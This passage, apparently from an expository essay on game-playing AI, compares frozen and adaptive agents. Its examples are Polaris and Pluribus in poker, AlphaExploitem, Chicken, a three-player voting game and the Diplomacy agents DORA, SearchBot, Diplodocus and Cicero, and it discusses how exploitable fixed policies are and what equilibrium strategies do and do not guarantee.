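The loss in session 3 is weak evidence against adaptation. The standard deviation is about 6 big blinds per hand, so luck alone could move a 1,000-hand total by 190 big blinds, although the duplicate deals remove part of that luck. Johanson's luck-adjusted analysis suggests that Polaris should have won the session by 83. Over the whole match, the professionals won by $395, or 39.5 big blinds. One or two hands could account for that difference, according to the University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*.

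Polaris may have benefited from its opponents thinking it might be adapting, even when it was not. In the first session, Eslami wondered aloud whether he was facing a learning program or an equilibrium strategy that would not punish his experiments. By the last session, both professionals knew they were facing Mr. Pink again and that it did not learn. They had said earlier that a team of Mr. Pink and a slightly less aggressive Mr. Orange would be hard to play, because they could not tell whether a bet meant a strong hand or just an aggressive strategy.

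In 2008 an improved Polaris played seven members of a poker coaching site. Harris (2008), in *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*, reports that it won three matches, lost two and tied one. Michael Bowling, who led the research group, explained that the program now identified which common strategy a human was using and changed its own strategy to counter it. In *Artificial intelligence takes home the pot at the poker table* (2008), he added that players who had watched one match could face a completely different strategy in their own, which made it harder for the humans to compare notes.

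The program had five strategies to choose from, according to a later thesis (Johanson, 2016, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*). It may have compared them using the method in *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008), which the research group's news page lists among the papers behind Polaris (University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group, 2008). That method uses a hand played with one strategy to estimate how the others would have done, so the program doesn't have to lose money trying each one. If another strategy was twice as likely to make the same moves, for example, the result counts double for it. The estimate also covers other cards the program might have held and earlier points where it could have folded. The estimates may be biased in live play, because the program often doesn't see its opponent's cards.

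Harris also writes that Polaris used "counter-factual regret" to learn from hands it had lost to the humans. This is probably a misunderstanding, because counterfactual regret minimization is the method the group used to compute strategies through self-play before a match.

The 2008 match doesn't show how much the switching contributed. In the four Las Vegas matches, Polaris finished about 100 big blinds ahead over 4,000 hands, a margin that luck could easily explain. It had also trained for another year, and nobody played against a version that used only one strategy.

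### AlphaExploitem

Polaris chose among whole strategies, whereas AlphaExploitem, the poker agent by Murgoci and colleagues, adjusts each decision based on the session so far. Its weights stay fixed, but one part of its network processes a record of every completed hand against the current opponent.

Murgoci and colleagues trained the agent to use the session's history by having it play against its own strongest earlier versions and against simple hand-written players with obvious faults, such as a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time and a "calling station" that always calls. In Leduc poker, it also played a larger collection of its earlier versions, which could read the history too and so respond to the agent's actions.

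The table gives average winnings per hand, in big blinds, against the hand-written opponents. The last column gives the average that a best response to each opponent would win.

| Leduc opponents | With history | History hidden | Equilibrium strategy | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 used in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| 12 not used in training | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |

Reading the history roughly doubled the agent's winnings, even against opponents it had never played. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, winnings rose from 0.09 to 0.38 against the training opponents but only from 0.03 to 0.10 against new ones.

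None of these test opponents adapted to the agent. One of the new Kuhn opponents switched every 50 hands between playing as a maniac and always folding, regardless of what AlphaExploitem did. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measurements for opponents whose play changes. Some of the training opponents could adapt, which may have taught the agent some caution, but training against them doesn't show how well it plays against adaptive opponents.

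AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc. This shows that it makes few outright mistakes, but is weak evidence about how an opponent could exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always throws rock breaks even against an equilibrium player. A better test would train an adversary over whole sessions, so that it could learn to fake a weakness early and profit from the agent's reaction later. Since the agent's weights are fixed and it remembers only the current session, a trick that worked in one session could work again in the next.

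### What adaptive and frozen agents guarantee

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to compare the methods directly. The table gives average totals over 1,000 rounds, first against the worst possible opponent and then against the 40/30/30 player.

| Agent | Worst case | Against the 40/30/30 player |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen uniform player | 0 | 0 |
| Counting agent | About −1,000 | About +90 |
| Restricted response (rock 1/3, paper 2/3) | −333 | +67 |
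| Safe exploiter | 0 | 0 |
| No-regret learner | No worse than −47 | At least +53 |

The no-regret learner looks like the best compromise in this game, which suits it unusually well because it can calculate after each round what every throw would have won. In a large game, an agent has a huge number of situations to learn about and often can't see what its alternatives would have earned. The general guarantee would then allow losses far larger than any human match could produce. Choosing among five prepared strategies is much easier, but the agent can then do only about as well as the best of the five. UCB1's guarantee also assumes that each strategy's average result stays the same, and an opponent who changes their play can break that assumption.

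A frozen policy with exploitability ε loses at most ε*N* on average over *N* games, relative to the game value. The learner's worst-case loss grows only with the square root of *N*, so the learner eventually has the better guarantee, and sooner when ε is larger. In rock-paper-scissors, this takes about 220 rounds if the frozen policy is the 40/30/30 player, and about 2.2 million if the frozen policy's exploitability is a thousandth of a unit.

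## Games with more than two players or shared interests

The bounds in the last section all assume a single opponent whose gain is the agent's loss. If the players share some interests, or there are more than two of them, a fixed policy can do worse than a much cruder one even if it is an exact equilibrium strategy.

### A frozen agent in Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each decides whether to swerve. Each cell of the table gives the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

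| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent drives straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If one driver swerves with probability *q*, the other averages 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* by swerving and 4*q* by driving straight. These averages are equal when *q* is 1/2, so it is an equilibrium for both drivers to swerve half the time, and each then averages 2.

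If the agent is fixed at that mixture, the opponent averages 2 whatever they do. But if the opponent always drives straight, the agent averages 0.5, because it gets 1 when it swerves and 0 when it doesn't. It could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always swerving.

In a zero-sum game, the opponent's gain equals the agent's loss, so a limit on one also limits the other. In Chicken, the agent's equilibrium strategy still stops the opponent from averaging more than 2, but this no longer protects the agent. The opponent averages 2 whether they swerve or drive straight, so if they care only about their own payoff, they have no reason to prefer either. But the agent averages 3.5 if the opponent always swerves and only 0.5 if they always drive straight, so an opponent who wants to finish ahead of the agent should drive straight.

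Very small errors in the agent's policy can also have large effects, as the next table shows.

| Agent's frozen policy | Opponent's best reply | Opponent's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | Drive straight | 4 | 1 |
| Swerves 51% of the time | Drive straight | 2.04 | 0.51 |
| Swerves 50% of the time | Either | 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Swerves 49% of the time | Swerve | 1.98 | 3.51 |
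| Never swerves | Swerve | 1 | 4 |

Lowering the agent's swerve rate from 51% to 49% raises its average by 3 units, as long as the opponent gives the best reply. The opponent may take a while to find that reply, since someone who counts the agent's swerves needs about 6,800 games to tell 51% from an even split, by the formula for confirming an exploit.

### When freezing helps

An agent that never swerves does best in the table, because an opponent who learns this will swerve and take 1 instead of 0. The agent then gets 4, the highest payoff in the game. This works only because the agent keeps driving straight, however often the opponent tries doing the same.

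Von Stengel and Zamir analyse this commitment. They show that committing first does not hurt the leader, even if the players in the simultaneous game could coordinate through a shared random signal. But their leader chooses a commitment with the follower's reply in mind. Developers who freeze an agent at the even mixture chose that policy for a different reason, and the result does not imply that every commitment benefits the leader.

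The benefit also depends on the opponent learning to swerve. Until it does, both agents crash and get 0. If two developers each release a fixed agent that always drives straight, neither agent can learn, so both get 0 every time they meet.

Patching the agent weakens its commitment too. Suppose the opponent expects the developers to patch an agent that crashes too often. Each time the opponent deliberately drives straight into it, they give up the 1 unit they would have got by swerving. If the developers respond by making the agent always swerve, the opponent gets 4 units a game from then on, 3 more than before, and would recover the losses from a hundred deliberate crashes within 34 games. An opponent can put the same pressure on an agent that adapts online, like the no-regret learner that an opponent could teach to play right.

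When the players want the same thing, an opponent's learning can only help the agent. Suppose two drivers each score a point when they keep to the same side of the road. An agent that always keeps left scores nothing with a driver who keeps right, but once that driver learns to keep left, both score every time.

### Equilibria that do not fit together

A third player complicates even a zero-sum game. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a voting game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, nobody wins or loses. Otherwise, the two in the majority win half a unit each and the third player loses one.

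Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and a player who chooses differently from the other two loses a unit. Everybody choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everybody choosing 1, since a player who switched alone would lose a unit. If the agent's developers computed the first equilibrium and fixed the agent's choice at 0, while the other two players settled on 1, the agent would lose a unit in every game, although all three players would be following equilibrium strategies. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

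The agent could instead choose 0 half the time, which is an equilibrium strategy if the others do so too. Neither opponent can then gain by changing alone, but they can gain by changing together, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable changes by a single player. If both always choose 0, the agent is in the minority half the time and loses half a unit a game on average, while they win a quarter each.

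No frozen policy avoids this. An agent that chooses 0 with probability *p* loses *p* on average when both opponents choose 1, and 1 − *p* when both choose 0. At least one of these losses is a half or more. So although the game is symmetric among its three players and zero-sum, the best an agent can guarantee is an average loss of no more than half a unit per game.

The opponents don't need to make an agreement. Suppose the agent mixes evenly between 0 and 1, and one opponent happens to choose 0 in 60% of games. The other opponent, who is trying only to improve their own results, wins 0.05 a game on average by choosing 0 and loses 0.05 by choosing 1, so they learn to choose 0 every time. The first opponent now wins 0.25 by choosing 0 and loses 0.25 by choosing 1, so they also settle on 0. The agent does as badly as if the two had conspired. An agent that could adapt would switch to 0 as well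 and break even.

#### What a large pool of players changes

Ge and colleagues study when an agent can secure an *equal share*, meaning the average payoff in a symmetric game. An agent that learns what its opponents are doing can approximately secure this if they all use the same strategy and change it slowly. Ge and colleagues prove that in some games, an agent can't be sure of an equal share if its opponents use different strategies or can change them freely.

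A large website comes close to meeting these conditions. If *N* people join *n*-player tables at random, playing against *n* − 1 of them is nearly the same as playing against *n* − 1 copies of the average player. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 2(*n* − 2)²/*N*, or 0.0032 for six-player tables on a site with 10,000 players. One agent is also unlikely to change the average player much. Neither point applies to a private table where the same five people play the agent every night.

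Developers can study how a population plays before they freeze an agent, but training by self-play alone ignores this information. Ge and colleagues constructed a 30-player game with fixed opponents to show how poorly self-play can perform as a result. Self-play always converged to an equilibrium strategy that lost 12.67 units a game against those opponents. A multiplicative-weights learner that trained against the opponents' actual strategy won 1 unit a game.

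### Pluribus in six-player poker

In practice, self-play can work very well with more than two players. Pluribus learned six-player no-limit hold'em by playing against copies of itself, without using human games. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) say that Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. It searches during a hand, but its policy was still frozen by the definition used here.

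Brown and Sandholm set the practical goal of beating elite professionals consistently, rather than guaranteeing an equilibrium. Their algorithm converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but may not with six players, and they doubt that playing one would be wise in such a game anyway. Their example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If the players each compute one separately, their points are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

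They tested Pluribus in two formats:

| Format | Hands | Pluribus's result (mbb/game) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals and one Pluribus | 10,000 | +48 | 25 |
| One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | +32 | 15 |

These results use AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. Thirteen professionals took part in the first format, five at a time, over 12 days. In the second format, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands, without facing each other. Both lost on average, though Ferguson's loss of 25 mbb/game is small enough that luck could explain it.

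The second format tests the kind of protection an equilibrium offers, because only one player at the table can depart from Pluribus's strategy. Dewey and colleagues used the same arrangement when they trained one exploiter against two copies of Solly. An equilibrium gives no guarantee when five professionals are at the table, because several of them can change their play at once.

But according to *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), the organisers asked those five players not to collude intentionally, which the rules of poker forbid anyway. They also paid each player according to their own results, so nobody had a reason to lose money just to hurt Pluribus. As the voting game shows, opponents can end up playing jointly without breaking such a rule, but the ban excluded the most direct way of ganging up on the agent.

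Still, the players had a fair chance to study Pluribus individually. Everyone kept the same alias throughout, and the organisers made no effort to hide which one was the program. But the players lacked time, as each professional played only about 3,850 hands on average. Brown and Sandholm say that AIVAT reduces variance by a factor of about nine, which implies an uncorrected standard deviation of roughly 7.5 big blinds per hand. A player watching only their own winnings would then need about 15,000 hands to confirm an advantage of 100 mbb/game.

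The experiment is good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than these professionals over a few thousand hands each, but it can't show how the professionals would have done after a year of playing against it. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat programs for Dota 2 and StarCraft II as they gained experience, and suggest this may be because the programs' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. Pluribus's method had no such guarantee in six-player poker either. The researchers kept the code private because people play poker for money, so outsiders had no copy to train an adversary against.

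### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, unlike in poker, players usually need to help each other to do well. Seven players control the armies and fleets of European powers, and whoever controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit may support another player's attack or defence. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

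Researchers usually divide one point among the seven players of an unfinished game in proportion to the square of the number of centres each controls. The average score is therefore one seventh, or 14.3%.

#### Two training runs that could not cooperate

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play, then repeated the training from a different random start. One copy from the first run scored 7.5% when it played six copies from the second, and one copy from the second run scored 3.2% against six from the first. If one run had simply produced a better player, its lone copy should have scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players.

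The likely explanation is that each run had developed its own conventions. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it is meant to support, so two players who would both benefit from an attack can fail because they expect different attacks. Bakhtin and colleagues think the runs may have reached different equilibria. They can't confirm that either run reached one, but the problem is the same as in the voting game.

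#### Experts against six fixed copies

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, avoided this problem by starting from human play. They trained a network, called the blueprint, to imitate people, and their agent SearchBot improves on it by looking one turn ahead. They were also concerned that people might adapt to an agent once it became common, an effect that average results don't measure.

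Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. In each game, one of the two men played against six identical copies of a program. Between them, they played 35 games against SearchBot, 35 against the blueprint, and 35 against DipNet, an earlier program. Gray and colleagues also trained programs to exploit two fixed networks.

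| Program | Experts' average score | Trained exploiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | Not reported |
| Blueprint | 22.5% | At least 54% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | At least 42%, against a weaker imitation |

The experts' score against SearchBot is equivalent to two outright wins in 35 games, while an average player would have the equivalent of five. They played each power against the other programs before playing it against SearchBot, so they had some practice. Gray and colleagues conclude that expert humans could not exploit SearchBot even in repeated play, but the sample is small. If every game had ended in an outright win for somebody, a player who broke even in the long run would still score this low about one time in ten.

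The blueprint results are a more important reason for caution. The trained exploiter scored more than twice as much as the experts against the same network, so a few dozen games were not enough for two of the world's best players to find all its weaknesses. They may have missed weaknesses in SearchBot too. Gray and colleagues could not train an exploiter against SearchBot because it took at least a minute over each turn. They trained one against a network that imitated SearchBot instead, and they think SearchBot is almost certainly harder to exploit than its imitation.

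#### The same gap with only two players

Not all of these weaknesses come from having seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA for a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, in which an exact equilibrium strategy would give the full guarantee. Top players could practise against it as much as they liked before their official games. In 26 official games, DORA averaged a score of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck.

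But a trained exploiter won 90.5% of its games against DORA, and still won 85.8% when DORA searched for extra moves during play. Like KataGo, DORA could beat the best people and still lose heavily to a program trained against it. The guarantee was available in this version of the game, but DORA was too far from equilibrium to benefit from it.

#### Why the agents played anonymously

In full seven-player Diplomacy, the researchers also had to worry that people would turn on the agent simply because it was a program. Each of the other six players needs allies and victims. Without talking, they have little to help them agree on a target, so a player they all know to be a program is an obvious choice.

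In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason for making their tournament anonymous. Sixty-two people played 200 games, with six of them and one program in each game. They knew that every game included an AI but not which player it was. The researchers also paid them by the hour, so that nobody would earn more by colluding.

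The main entrants were two versions of Diplodocus, which learns through self-play but stays close to human habits. They averaged 27% and 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points. DORA averaged 13% against the same group of people, which fits the idea that its conventions were the problem. Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus outperforms the best humans. SearchBot had earlier averaged 26.6% in 116 anonymous games played from several accounts on a public website.

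Meta's Cicero plays the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in writing. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that in 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Meta did not tell the players which games included an AI, partly because people treat an artificial negotiator differently. Gizmodo reports that the researchers found no in-game messages suggesting that anyone suspected an AI.

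Anonymity made this a fairer test of how well Cicero negotiates and plans, but it left opponents little chance to learn about the agent, as it did in AlphaStar's ladder games. Meta counts 82 human opponents, six in each game, who each met Cicero about three times on average without knowing it. Cicero's score is strong evidence of success against people who think they are playing other people, but it doesn't guarantee success against six players who recognise the agent and remember how it behaved last time.

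Players who learn a fixed policy's habits might not all become its enemies. Bakhtin and colleagues note that Diplomacy players use what they know of each other's styles to decide whom to trust. They asked three experts to review games played by programs from a Diplomacy tournament, with the programs' names removed. One expert said he would most like to cooperate with one of the Diplodocus versions, partly because what made it change alliances was quite predictable, though he added that this was "potentially exploitable".
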